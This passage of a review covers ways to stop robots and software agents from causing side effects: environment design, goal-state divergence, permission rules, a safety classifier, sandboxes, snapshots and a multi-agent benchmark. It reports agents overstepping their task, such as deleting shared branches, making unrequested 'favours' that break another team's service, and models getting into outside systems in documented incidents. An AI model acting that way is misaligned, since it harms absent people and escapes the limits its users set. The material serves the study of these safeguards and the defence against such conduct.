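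A fairer test would give the learning agent the missing features, allow both methods the same slack, and count the time people spend on each. Five observed runs and one sheet would probably still take less effort than 500 approvals. But if the robot can recognise rugs, a few corrections might take less effort than either.

### Later tests

Later research has mostly developed the feedback approach, in some cases using physical robots. Rustagi and Saisubramanian extended the lexicographic approach to groups of robots. Their method took about 4 minutes to plan for 100 underwater robots, 12 minutes for 100 warehouse robots and almost three and a half hours for 100 kitchen robots. They also tested an extended version on two real robots in a space where some harm was inevitable. The share of harmful states the robots encountered fell from about 40% to 10%.

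In the simulations, some harm remained even when every robot revised its plan, because each still had to do its own task as well as possible. Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute this to the problem, not to their method. In the kitchen, though, robots caused a side effect by carrying food near smelly rubbish bins, and someone able to change the environment might have solved this by moving the bins. A central monitor already knew the penalties, so the experiments tested how well robots can act on them, not how well they can learn them from people.

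In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a simulated robot chooses which states to ask about and what kind of feedback to request. Its choices depend on how much effort each kind requires, how likely the person is to respond, and how well the robot's predictions have matched earlier answers. Corrections again needed the fewest queries. Combining them with other kinds of feedback often helped, but the best order varied. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in a box-pushing task and after them in a task with vases.

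This robot adds the task reward and the learned penalty instead of ranking them, so no slack limits the delay. In the vase task, the average cost of reaching the goal rose 75%, from 36 to 63. It rose about 36% in an outdoor navigation task and 16% in box-pushing. Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that task performance didn't suffer substantially, but a 75% increase is three times the slack allowed in the earlier driving experiments. Some owners would accept that delay to save their vases, but each owner should be able to decide.

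The box-pushing task also allowed a solution between the two approaches. The robot could wrap the box, for one unit of cost, and then push it through a hazard zone without doing harm. Giving an agent a way to protect its surroundings could help when nobody is around to lay a sheet, but the agent still has to learn when protection is needed.

*Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), an expanded version of this work, includes the most realistic test. Thirty people taught a robot arm to carry a soft toy and a rigid box across a table without hitting other objects. When the arm chose both which states to ask about and what kind of feedback to request, its average penalty was 3.83, compared with 10.50 when it asked only for demonstrations and 11.55 when it asked about random states. An earlier method that adapts to how reliably people answer averaged 5.00. The difference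 between 3.83 and 5.00 is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

People found giving approval less demanding than giving demonstrations, with average workload scores of 2.11 and 2.62 on a seven-point scale. The adaptive method's workload wasn't significantly lower than any alternative's. These results are encouraging for feedback, but the arm's state already included where the obstacles were and whether they were fragile. None of these later studies tests what happens when a person can move the fragile objects, so the 2022 comparison is still the most direct of these studies.

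### Which approach to use

Whether to change the environment or correct the agent depends mainly on who controls the environment, whether the agent can represent the harm, and whether it can avoid the harm without giving up more task performance than it is allowed to.

| Can the user change the environment? | Can the agent represent the harm? | Is there a clean route within the slack? | What to try first |
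|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct the agent, unless a cheap change would save many detours |
| Yes | Yes | No | Change the environment |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Change the environment |
| No | Yes | Yes | Correct the agent |
| No | Yes | No | Correct the agent to reduce the harm, then decide whether the rest is acceptable |
| No | No | Yes or no | Add the missing feature, or use the agent elsewhere |

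Users can check the second condition before giving hours of feedback. They can put the robot in two situations that differ only in the harm, such as pushing a box over bare boards and over a rug, and compare how its software represents them. If the representations are identical, feedback can't teach the robot to treat the situations differently. Once the harmful actions are known, users can check the third condition by running the slack procedure. The third condition isn't met if the result is infinite or higher than the user will accept.

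The table applies only when the harm is tolerable, since an agent that could injure someone shouldn't put its task first. The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues also advises against shaping the environment when the agent's model and policy change frequently, although this is less of a concern for robust modifications such as covering the whole rug.

When people plan to both change the environment and correct the agent, they should usually change the environment first. If a robot learns to avoid a rug and its owner then covers the rug with a sheet, the robot may keep taking the detour, because its features may not distinguish a covered rug from a bare one. If the owner lays the sheet first, they can save their feedback for damage the sheet doesn't prevent.

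## Finding modifications from a model of what the user expects

Environment shaping relies on someone to recognise the damage a robot does and set a penalty for it. In the master's thesis *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, Sikes (2025) objects that Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's method needs too much human intervention for most real settings. Sikes would give the software a model of what the user expects the robot to do, and have it search for changes that make the result match that expectation. The objection is slightly unfair, because a program can also do the searching in environment shaping once it has the list and the penalties. But setting a penalty for every kind of damage takes considerable work, which a search based on expectations avoids.

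### Environment design

This kind of search belongs to a field called environment design. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes, 2009) sets out its general form, building on earlier work by Zhang and Parkes. An interested party wants to influence an agent whose way of making decisions is fixed, and can make only limited changes to the agent's surroundings. For example, a website's owner might rearrange its pages so that visitors contribute more, or someone might place obstacles that alter a robot's plans. The party chooses from a set of admissible changes, which always includes making none. A goal function scores the agent's decision together with the change that led to it. One such function is the designer's utility in environment shaping, which is damage prevented minus cost.

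This framework is less affected by ties between equally good routes, which can make sample runs misleading. Zhang, Chen and Parkes assume that an agent with several equally good options takes the one the interested party likes least. If a robot could equally well pass the vase or the sofa, the party plans as if it will pass the vase.

The party also doesn't need to know the agent's preferences in advance. It guesses them, makes a change that would work if the guess were right, and watches what the agent does. If the result falls short, it rules out that guess and tries another. Suppose there are 20 possible sets of preferences, the goal function ranges from 0 to 100, and the party wants to come within 1 of the best achievable score. The party then needs at most 7 + 20 = 27 rounds. This assumes the agent doesn't consider how its behaviour will affect later changes, since otherwise it might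 have a reason to mislead the party.

*Equi-Reward Utility Maximizing Design in Stochastic Environments* (Keren, Pineda et al., 2017) studies the simpler case in which the designer and the agent want the same thing. In its main example, a vacuum robot has to clean a living room quickly. The designer can remove furniture that blocks the robot's way or lay high-friction tiles where it tends to slip, up to a fixed number of changes. One of the paper's methods treats these changes as the first steps of the robot's own plan, so an ordinary planner can choose the changes and the route together.

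The experiments covered small problems in six domains. Making one to three changes reduced the expected cost of the task by an average of 15% to 54%, depending on the domain and the number of changes. For the vacuum robot, one change reduced it by 15% and two by 17%. The search solved none of the ten vacuum problems for three changes within the 30-minute limit, so the designer needed a faster search method.

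### Skipping modifications that can't be the best

In *Efficient Heuristic Search for Optimal Environment Redesign*, Keren, Pineda and colleagues (2019) reduce the search by testing one modification in place of several others. A modification $\delta'$ dominates another modification $\delta$ if

$$V^*(\vec{\delta} \cdot \delta) \le V^*(\vec{\delta} \cdot \delta')$$

for every sequence $\vec{\delta}$ of earlier changes. Here $V^*$ is the best expected reward the agent can get, including through any further changes that the budget allows. The agent therefore does at least as well with $\delta'$ as with $\delta$, whatever the designer has already changed.

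Suppose the owner of a vacuum robot is willing to remove one piece of furniture. Removing the armchair cuts the cleaning time from 30 minutes to 24. The corner by the window contains five other pieces, and a simulation with the whole corner cleared gives 26 minutes. Clearing the corner is at least as good as removing any one piece from it, so none of the five can bring the time below 26 minutes, and the owner can skip them all after a single test. If clearing the corner had given 20 minutes, the owner would still have to test the pieces separately. An estimate that is too optimistic wastes time, but it can't make the search miss the best modification.

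The dominating modification need not be possible in practice. For a tile that cuts the chance of slipping from 50% to 10%, Keren and colleagues use the value of an imaginary tile that prevents slipping altogether. They also store the value of a cleared corner and reuse it for every piece of furniture there.

Testing a whole bundle of changes is safe if their order doesn't matter and none of them ever leaves the agent worse off. Changes that only give the agent more options meet both conditions, since an agent that plans perfectly can ignore an option it doesn't want.

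On vacuum problems that every method could solve, an exhaustive search took about 230 seconds to find the best three changes, while a method that reused stored values took about 6. In a block-stacking domain with four changes, the 2017 planning method examined about 795,000 candidate designs, many of them repeatedly, and the new method examined about 1,900. But the new method was slower in a variant where blocks can explode, taking 178 seconds to choose two changes compared with 104 for the older method.

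Side effects can break the second condition. Clearing the corner might open a shorter route past a vase, and a robot that doesn't account for vases would take it. Removing all five pieces could then cause more damage than removing one, so we couldn't infer the damage from removing each piece alone from the damage with the corner cleared. Keren and colleagues warn that their estimates aren't safe for environment design in general.

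The shortcut should still work for modifications that don't change the robot's route and never cause damage. Suppose a list contains ten protective sheets for different parts of a room, and laying all ten reduces the penalty from 20 to 18. No single sheet can then prevent more than 2 units of damage. If moving the vase has a utility of 4, the designer can reject all ten sheets after one test.

### Measuring the gap between expectation and result

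Sikes instead uses environment design to make the robot leave the world as the user expects to find it. The method describes the world as a set of statements that are each true or false, such as "the plants are watered". It uses two models, one of what the robot can do and one of what the user believes it can do. Both contain the same statements and goal, but they may differ in other ways. For example, the user may not know that the robot can use a hose.

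Goal state divergence is the set of facts on which the two final states disagree:

$$GSD(\pi_H, \pi_R) = S_H \,\triangle\, S_R.$$

Here $\pi_H$ is the plan the user expects and $\pi_R$ is the robot's plan. $S_H$ and $S_R$ are the sets of facts true when each plan ends, and $\triangle$ selects the facts in only one of the two sets.

Several plans may achieve the same goal, and the software may not know which one the user has in mind. Sikes therefore calculates the largest and smallest number of differing facts over all pairs of possible plans:

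$$GD^{\uparrow} = \max_{\pi_H,\, \pi_R} |GSD(\pi_H, \pi_R)|, \qquad GD^{\downarrow} = \min_{\pi_H,\, \pi_R} |GSD(\pi_H, \pi_R)|.$$

The true number lies between these bounds. Sikes also approximates the divergence by the difference between them, but that difference measures uncertainty. If both bounds are 4, the difference is zero, even though the robot's result departs from the user's expectation on four facts.

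The designer then looks for the cheapest set of changes $\xi$ from the modification set $U$ that brings both bounds within chosen limits:

$$\min_{\xi \subseteq U} C(\xi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad GD^{\downarrow}_{\xi} \le \ell \;\text{ and }\; GD^{\uparrow}_{\xi} \le u.$$

Unlike the designer in environment shaping, this one can combine several entries without having to list the combination separately.

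### The greenhouse

In the thesis's main example, a user asks a robot to water plants that stand under heat lamps, expecting it to use a watering can. The robot picks up a hose instead and sprays the lamps, which shatter and set the greenhouse on fire.

For illustration, suppose the models contain five facts: the plants are watered, the can is off its shelf, the hose is unrolled, the lamps are broken, and the greenhouse is on fire. The robot doesn't put its tools away, and using the hose always starts a fire. The user expects the first two facts to be true at the end and the others false. If the robot uses only the hose, the plants are watered but the other four facts differ from what the user expects. If it uses only the can, nothing differs. The bounds are therefore 0 and 4.

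| Modification | Cost | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Fit a reel that rewinds the hose | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Put the can nearby and the hose far away | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Cover the lamps | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Lock the hose away | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If the designer accepts no divergence, the cheapest solution is to lock the hose away. If the designer accepts a divergence of up to 2, covering the lamps is enough, because the only remaining differences are that the robot may have used the hose and left the can on its shelf. If the limit is 3, the cheapest solution is the reel, which ensures that the hose is rewound but doesn't prevent the greenhouse from burning down.

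That last result follows from counting every fact equally. Raising the cost of an undesirable modification doesn't always stop the designer from choosing it, because the limits must be met whatever the cost. In environment shaping, a high enough cost can make the designer leave a room unchanged. Here, if the upper limit is zero, the designer locks the hose away even at a cost of 300, because nothing else on the list meets the limit.

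#### Counting only likely plans

Moving the can closer looks useless in the table because the upper bound includes every possible plan, however inefficient. Sikes points out that this would include a robot that circles ten times before watering the plants. In an appendix, Sikes restricts the robot to its cheapest plans and assumes that the probability that a user expects a plan falls with its cost $c$:

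$$P(\pi) \propto e^{-\beta c(\pi)}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ represents how strongly users expect efficient behaviour. With $\beta = 1$, a plan that costs 10 units more than another is about 22,000 times less likely, so the software can safely ignore it.

Suppose moving the tools makes using the can the robot's optimal plan. The upper bound over these restricted plans falls to zero, and the designer's cost is 1 instead of 3. But the hose is still there, so the robot will fetch it if someone leaves the can outside one morning. Locking the hose away prevents this, although the robot then can't water the plants until the can is back.

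### Letting a planner do the search

To calculate a bound, Sikes combines both models into a single planning problem. The planner completes the task in the user's model, then in the robot's model, and then compares the two results one fact at a time. Each comparison adds a penalty that depends on whether the results agree. If the penalty for agreement is very large, the lowest-cost plan contains as many disagreements as possible, which gives the upper bound. Penalizing disagreement heavily instead gives the lower bound. The penalty has to exceed the cost of any plan the planner could need, so that it never accepts a worse match to save a few steps.

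The planner finds modifications in an extra stage at the start, where it can change the initial state of both models. The algorithm first looks for a single change that would let both plans end in exactly the same state. If it finds one but the upper bound is too high, it rules out that change and looks for another. After exhausting the single changes, it tries pairs, and so on. Every change has the same cost in this version, so the first acceptable set is also the cheapest. The published listing starts with one change, so the designer should first check whether the unmodified environment already meets the limits.

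The lower bound is still needed when the upper limit is zero, even though it can never exceed the upper bound, because it rules out designs that leave the robot unable to complete the task. If someone locked away both the hose and the can, the robot would have no plan, and so no plan with an unexpected result. The algorithm rejects this design because it can't find a pair of plans that complete the task.

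### Results on planning benchmarks

Sikes tested the method on five domains from the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning software. Each domain had five problems, and each problem had five versions, making 125 versions in total. To create a mismatch, Sikes deleted five random facts from the user's initial state in each version. The test required both bounds to be zero, and each run was limited to 60 minutes. The table averages the published times over the five problems in each domain and compares the method with one that tries every possible design in turn.

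| Domain | Task | Facts per problem | Planner-guided search | Trying designs in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Stack blocks | 71–89 | 95 s | 415 s |
| Depot | Deliver and stack crates | 58–94 | 76 s | 396 s |
| Elevator | Take passengers to their floors | 38–81 | 4 s | 19 s |
| Logistics | Deliver packages by truck and plane | 62 | 32 s | 49 s |
| Zenotravel | Fly passengers between cities | 67–95 | 7 s | 30 s |

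The planner-guided search was four to five times as fast in four of the domains but only about 1.5 times as fast in Logistics. The gain was probably smaller there because both methods have to calculate the upper bound, which alone took 26 to 29 seconds.

Sikes concludes that the method achieved perfect alignment in every domain. However, every problem was certain to have a solution, because restoring the five deleted facts was always enough. The thesis gives solving times but not the number of changes in each solution, which could be at most five.

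Putting back a deleted fact doesn't alter the robot's surroundings either. The fact was already true in the robot's model, so the change affects only the user's model. In a real greenhouse, this would mean telling the user something rather than moving the hose. The benchmarks therefore test search speed well but provide little evidence that rearranging an environment prevents harm.

A smaller experiment with the Elevator domain removed the guarantee. Sikes randomly added and deleted initial facts, then allowed between one and five changes. Both bounds fell on average as the number of allowed changes grew, but both reached zero on only one problem. This experiment is more informative than the main test because a real user's beliefs won't always be a few permitted changes away from the truth.

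Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2026) have since published the method in a conference paper with the same title. They again evaluate it on planning benchmarks, so a natural next step would be to test it with real users in a physical environment.

### Expectations in place of penalties

The method saves the user from watching sample runs and assigning penalties, but someone has to supply the model of the user's beliefs. Sikes suggests that software could learn this model from data and reuse it for people with similar beliefs. The model might already be known in some workplaces, such as those where staff have long used an earlier version of the robot. Reusing a model has risks, though. An experienced gardener may expect the robot to use the hose on one side of the greenhouse, while a new employee doesn't. Software using the gardener's model wouldn't try to prevent that surprise for the new employee.

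Divergence also measures surprise, not harm. If a cleaning robot scuffs the skirting board every week, its owner will come to expect the scuffs. A model that includes this expectation gives a divergence of zero, although the owner may still dislike the damage. A pleasant surprise, such as the robot putting the can back on its shelf, increases the divergence.

A harder problem is that the robot's model has to predict the harm. The greenhouse software can predict the fire only if its model includes the fact that cold water breaks hot lamps. In environment shaping, by contrast, the designer can notice a dirty rug even if the robot's model doesn't include rugs.

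A strict limit can help even if neither model contains the lamps or the fire. Using the hose still differs from what the user expects, because the hose ends up unrolled and the can stays on its shelf. With an upper limit of zero, the designer therefore locks the hose away, which prevents the fire. This is an advantage over counting only known damage, since unfamiliar methods are more likely to have consequences nobody considered. But it wouldn't help a user who expects the hose and has also forgotten about the lamps.

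Counting facts equally makes the result depend on how finely someone describes the world. If each of the greenhouse's ten lamps has its own fact, breaking them all counts ten times as much as leaving the hose unrolled, but if one fact covers all the lamps, the two count the same. Sikes leaves separating harmless differences from hazardous ones to future work. This looks feasible, because the planner already assigns a penalty to each comparison and could assign a larger one to a fire than to a misplaced can. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* accepts any interested party's objective and measure, so the measure could be weighted. Weights would have no effect if the limit were zero, because no difference would then be acceptable.

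Until such weights exist, users have to express their priorities through the facts they include, the costs they set and the modifications they allow. They also have to write the modification set and carry out the chosen changes, which field studies suggest people don't enjoy. Only the search avoids the need for human intervention, although Sikes describes the method as a whole that way.

The results would be much more useful if the software showed the user the four facts that might differ in the greenhouse and asked which ones matter. A user who minds only the broken lamps and the fire could answer in a few seconds, without estimating a penalty for either. The software would then compare only those two facts. Covering the lamps at a cost of 2 would bring the upper bound to zero, and the user could keep the hose.

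## Applying permission lists to software agents

Agents built on language models edit files, run commands and use people's accounts, and they cause side effects much as the box-pushing robot does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples based on the company's incident log for its coding agent, Claude Code. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.

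Both lists from the formal work have counterparts in software:

| Formal work | Coding agent |
|---|---|
| Free features | Files in the project folder, commands the user always allows |
| Locked features | Files and commands the user forbids |
| Unknown features | Anything the agent has to ask about |
| Revertible features | Files under version control, which keeps earlier versions |
| Modifications to the environment | Sandboxes, snapshots, database branches, automatic tests |
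| Slack | The delay and unfinished work the user will accept |

### Rules about commands

Anthropic defines three kinds of rule that Claude Code's users can write: an allow rule lets the agent use a tool without asking, an ask rule makes it ask every time, and a deny rule blocks the tool. The program checks deny rules first, so a deny rule overrides an allow rule. A sample settings file from Anthropic allows the agent to run a project's tests, but blocks a command that transfers data over the internet and prevents the agent from reading files that typically hold passwords.

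These permission rules resemble the free, unknown and locked features in Zhang, Durfee and Singh's lists, but they apply to commands rather than to the state of the world. A rule that lets an agent run the tests is harmless in most projects, but if a project's tests begin by emptying a database, the rule permits that too. The linear program would prevent this because it forbids the resulting state, whichever command produces it.

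A coding agent can't use that method, because the method needs a complete model. A single command can run a program that the agent just wrote, so nobody can list the possible actions in advance, let alone their results.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* defines a rule that is closer to the formal work. Let $W_s(\mathcal{A})$ be the set of files and settings that an action $\mathcal{A}$ would change in state $s$, and let $T_j$ be the set that agent $j$ needs to change for its task. The rule permits the action only if

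$$W_s(\mathcal{A}) \subseteq T_j.$$

Here $T_j$ serves as the set of free features, and everything else is locked regardless of the command. But someone has to write $T_j$ before the agent starts, which is easy for "change the page size in this file" and hard for "find out why the website is slow", where the agent has to investigate before anyone knows which files need changing.

### Approving actions one at a time

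When no rule covers a command, the agent can ask the user to approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests; an earlier figure from the company was 93%. A high approval rate isn't alarming in itself, since a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in a thousand were dangerous. However, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They may read plans more closely than commands, though plans may also contain more to object to.

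An experiment gives better evidence that people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Adding the testers' judgement to the check would have caught six more. The testers were not working on their own projects, so real users may be more careful, but they would have to be far more careful to match the check.

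Many users bypass some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. An allowlist written to stop interruptions is likely to permit far too much, unlike the whitelists in the formal work, which were more likely to be too restrictive.

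The company has since replaced most prompts with the automatic check. The agent may always use read-only tools, and it may edit files inside the project folder because the user can restore them through version control. These files are like Zhang, Durfee and Singh's revertible features, except that the user restores them. A second model, called a classifier, reviews each remaining action alongside the user's messages and blocks actions that seem dangerous and unrequested.

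The classifier needs to read the messages because whether a change is a side effect depends on the request. Deleting a branch may be the whole task in one request and an accident in another, so a fixed list would be wrong in one of those cases. This flexibility makes the check less reliable than a ban. In Anthropic's first tests, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it.

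When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. It turns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Counting blocked actions is a crude substitute for proving that no safe policy exists, but it doesn't require a model of the computer.

### What developers and users do

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build agents for customers and office staff. The developers described several ways of restricting their agents, and many used more than one:

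| Restriction | Developers who described it |
|---|---|
| Fixing actions, responses or output formats in advance | 15 |
| Validating what the agent did, often with another model | 14 |
| Controlling which data and tools the agent can access | 9 |
| Limiting the tools and how the agent uses them | 8 |
| Requiring a person to confirm, approve or revise actions | 7 |
| Giving the agent easier or narrower goals | 5 |

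These numbers probably understate how common each restriction is, because each developer analysed only one risk in detail. They also come from a single company, and Lee and colleagues chose people who had already worked on such risks.

Some of the restrictions closely match the refinements that Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed. One developer's agent could use a sales database or Google Search, but never both together, to keep confidential data out of searches. Like the rule about interior and exterior doors, this permission depends on another feature. Another developer designed its agent's actions so that people could undo them, though it and one other developer acknowledged that this wasn't possible for every action.

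Twenty-two of the developers mentioned extra engineering work, which continued after release because they had to maintain the controls. Twelve said that restrictions could make the agent perform worse, and six mentioned the time and money spent on additional computation. One developer said of limiting an agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". In the formal work, slack measures only the loss in performance and the additional computation. A designer who also counted the engineering work might choose a few coarse restrictions over many precise ones.

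Seventeen developers worried that the controls were inconsistent, since many of the controls rely on language models. A model that checks another model adds a second component that can make mistakes. This is a good reason to prefer restrictions that ordinary software enforces, where they exist.

Users of browsing agents, which click through websites on a person's behalf, want something similar. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 221 Reddit posts and interviewed 14 users in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*. One interviewee wanted the agent to wait for confirmation before every sensitive operation, but not to ask constantly. People gave confirming every step as one reason agents were too slow, and one user estimated that agents took five to ten times as long as conventional methods. Agents have become much faster since, so waiting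 for approval probably now accounts for a larger share of the delay.

Others suggested limits that wouldn't require their attention. They proposed a maximum payment, a single folder in which the agent could work, and an equivalent of "robots.txt", the file that lists which pages of a website automated visitors should leave alone. Some already ran agents in virtual machines or on a spare device. The study was designed to collect experiences, so it can't show how common these habits are. Still, users without any formal model of side effects arrived at both lists, one for the agent and one for its surroundings.

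### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around a program. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from October 2025, describes one for the commands that Claude Code runs. These commands can change files only in the current folder and can reach only approved internet addresses. The same limits apply to any programs the commands start. In a related version that runs on remote servers, the user's passwords and signing keys stay outside the sandbox. A separate program attaches them to a request only after checking, for example, that the agent is sending its code to the right branch.

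The sandbox fits partly in both lists. Its settings list the places the agent may change, much like free features. But it also limits what can happen whatever the agent plans to do, like a locked cabinet around a vase. If it covers everything the user wants to protect, and the agent can still do its task, it meets Saisubramanian and colleagues' definition of robust shaping, so it should keep working after an update changes the agent's behaviour.

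A sandbox also means the user doesn't have to list configurations. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's designer compares configurations of a room, but nobody could list those of a computer, since a single text file can hold more different texts than anyone could count. The user only has to specify the sandbox's boundary, and everything outside it stays as it was.

In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. A session that would have had 60 prompts would have about ten. If attention fades as it did among the paid testers, people would also read the remaining prompts more carefully, although Anthropic did not test this combination.

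A sandbox can stop an agent from doing its work. An agent that needs to download a new software library has to get the address approved or find another approach. Each new capability needs configuring, and some tasks need access that a strict sandbox rules out. According to Anthropic, the built-in sandbox also covers only shell commands, so users who want the same limits on the agent's other tools have to put the whole agent in a container or virtual machine. Isolation fails when someone misconfigures it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models got into outside companies' systems. The company found that supposedly offline tests had an internet connection, and it believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

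### Snapshots and branches

A sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it. An agent that has to reorganise a customer database needs permission to change that database. To protect the original, the user can give the agent a branch, a separate copy that shares unchanged data with the original. If the agent deletes the wrong customers, the user discards the branch. This is the closest software equivalent of covering the rug, because the agent carries out the same plan but any damage is to a disposable copy.

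A branch, or separate copy of the agent's environment, is safe only if it includes everything the agent's work depends on. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that loads data in a Python program and tries out different ways of organising a database. If only the database is branched, the program may still hold outdated information about it, and if only the program is branched, the agent's trial changes reach the shared database. The branch therefore has to capture files, memory and the database at the same moment.

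Current databases perform poorly when agents create many branches. Ang and colleagues tested five systems on a benchmark in which an agent repeatedly makes a branch, changes it and evaluates the result. None completed it. In a 1,000-step search, one system finished 3% of the steps because it limited the number of simultaneous branches, and another finished 17% in two hours. These results matter less to someone who only wants one safe copy before a risky change.

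Snapshots of files and running programs are more practical. Ang and colleagues' tool saved the file system in 66 milliseconds, and a gigabyte of files and memory in 1.46 seconds. Taking a snapshot before each of 200 actions would add about 13 seconds for the file system alone, or about five minutes with memory included. Most users would probably accept 13 seconds on a long task, and could keep the slower snapshots for actions that are hard to undo.

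Restoring a user's computer doesn't undo what an agent has done through an outside service, such as sending an email. Ang and colleagues suggest that such services should offer versioned interfaces, or that agents should practise on a simulation or a replay of earlier responses. Until then, actions that affect anything outside the computer should require approval or be banned, even when everything on the computer is backed up.

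Restoring a snapshot can also be more drastic than people want, because it removes the useful work done since it was taken. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, collected 1,130 comparisons of plans for repairing damage an agent had done. People tended to prefer quick, targeted repairs to thorough ones. But two people judging the same pair of plans agreed only slightly more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement). A company that sets one recovery procedure for all its staff will therefore disappoint many of them. It would help to let each user choose between restoring everything and repairing one file.

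### Tests that report harm to other people

All of these protections assume that whoever sets them up knows what needs protecting. This is harder in a shared project, where a change that suits two people may break something for a third. *The Helpful Agent Problem*, published in October 2026, tests this with two agents, Alice and Bob, working on separate tasks in the same codebase. Alice needs a change to a file that only Bob may edit. She is supposed to ask a reviewer, but the reviewer is unavailable. Bob could make the change for her as a favour, although nobody has told him to help her.

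The favour can harm an absent team. In one case, Alice's program needed to handle pages of 1,000 records, so Bob raised the limit for every program from 100 to 1,000. This broke a service belonging to the absent team. He could have added a separate limit for Alice's program instead. Every task had a harmless alternative like this, but the tests that the agents could see still passed after the harmful change, so the agents had no sign that anything was wrong.

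The researchers tried two kinds of remedy, the penalty described at the start and automatic feedback from tests, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 200 tasks per condition. When something broke, "raw" feedback named all the recently edited files, while "causal" feedback identified the exact change responsible.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours that did harm | Harmful favours per 100 tasks | Harmless favours per 100 tasks |
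|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34 | 43.5 |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17 | 53.5 |
| Raw feedback | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21 | 61.5 |
| Causal feedback | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18 | 69 |

The last two columns are products of the published percentages, and the penalty looks better by those figures than by the share of harmful favours. It halved the number of harmful favours, leaving slightly fewer than causal feedback did, but partly by discouraging help. In one matched pair of tasks, Bob made a harmless change without the penalty, but with it he only endorsed the change and left it to the absent reviewer. With causal feedback, the agents did about as little harm and completed many more harmless favours.

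The feedback resembles a change to the environment because the researchers left the agents' permissions and scores alone and changed what the project reported after each task. This is somewhat like fitting a rug with an alarm that sounds when the robot dirties it. Unlike a protective sheet, the alarm works only if the robot responds to it. The feedback also arrived after the damage, so it could improve only the agent's work on the next task. In these respects, it is closer to teaching the agent than to protecting the environment.

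The comparison is partly confounded because the agents in the penalty condition also received repeated feedback about harm. It also doesn't show how much other models would gain. In the main experiment, at most 1.4% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's favours harmed the absent team to begin with.

A stricter version would run the tests before each change and block any change that failed. The paper proves that this would prevent all harm to others under three conditions: the tests never pass a harmful change, approved changes are safe, and each agent's work on its own task is safe. The paper includes no experiments with this version, and real tests rarely cover everything that other people depend on.

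The same experiments compared instructions with changes to the environment. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer reduced favours only from 86% of tasks to 61%, because Bob still saw the requests in a shared channel and volunteered. The remaining favours were just as likely to do harm. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required stopped favours, but left Alice with no way to get the change she needed. Removing the shared channel cut favours to 20%.

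Keeping the reviewer available worked best. In a separate comparison, favours fell from 54% of tasks to none, while the share of tasks that Alice completed rose from 54% to 93%. However, a human reviewer who approves 97% of requests would probably approve some harmful changes, which the benchmark's reviewer never does.
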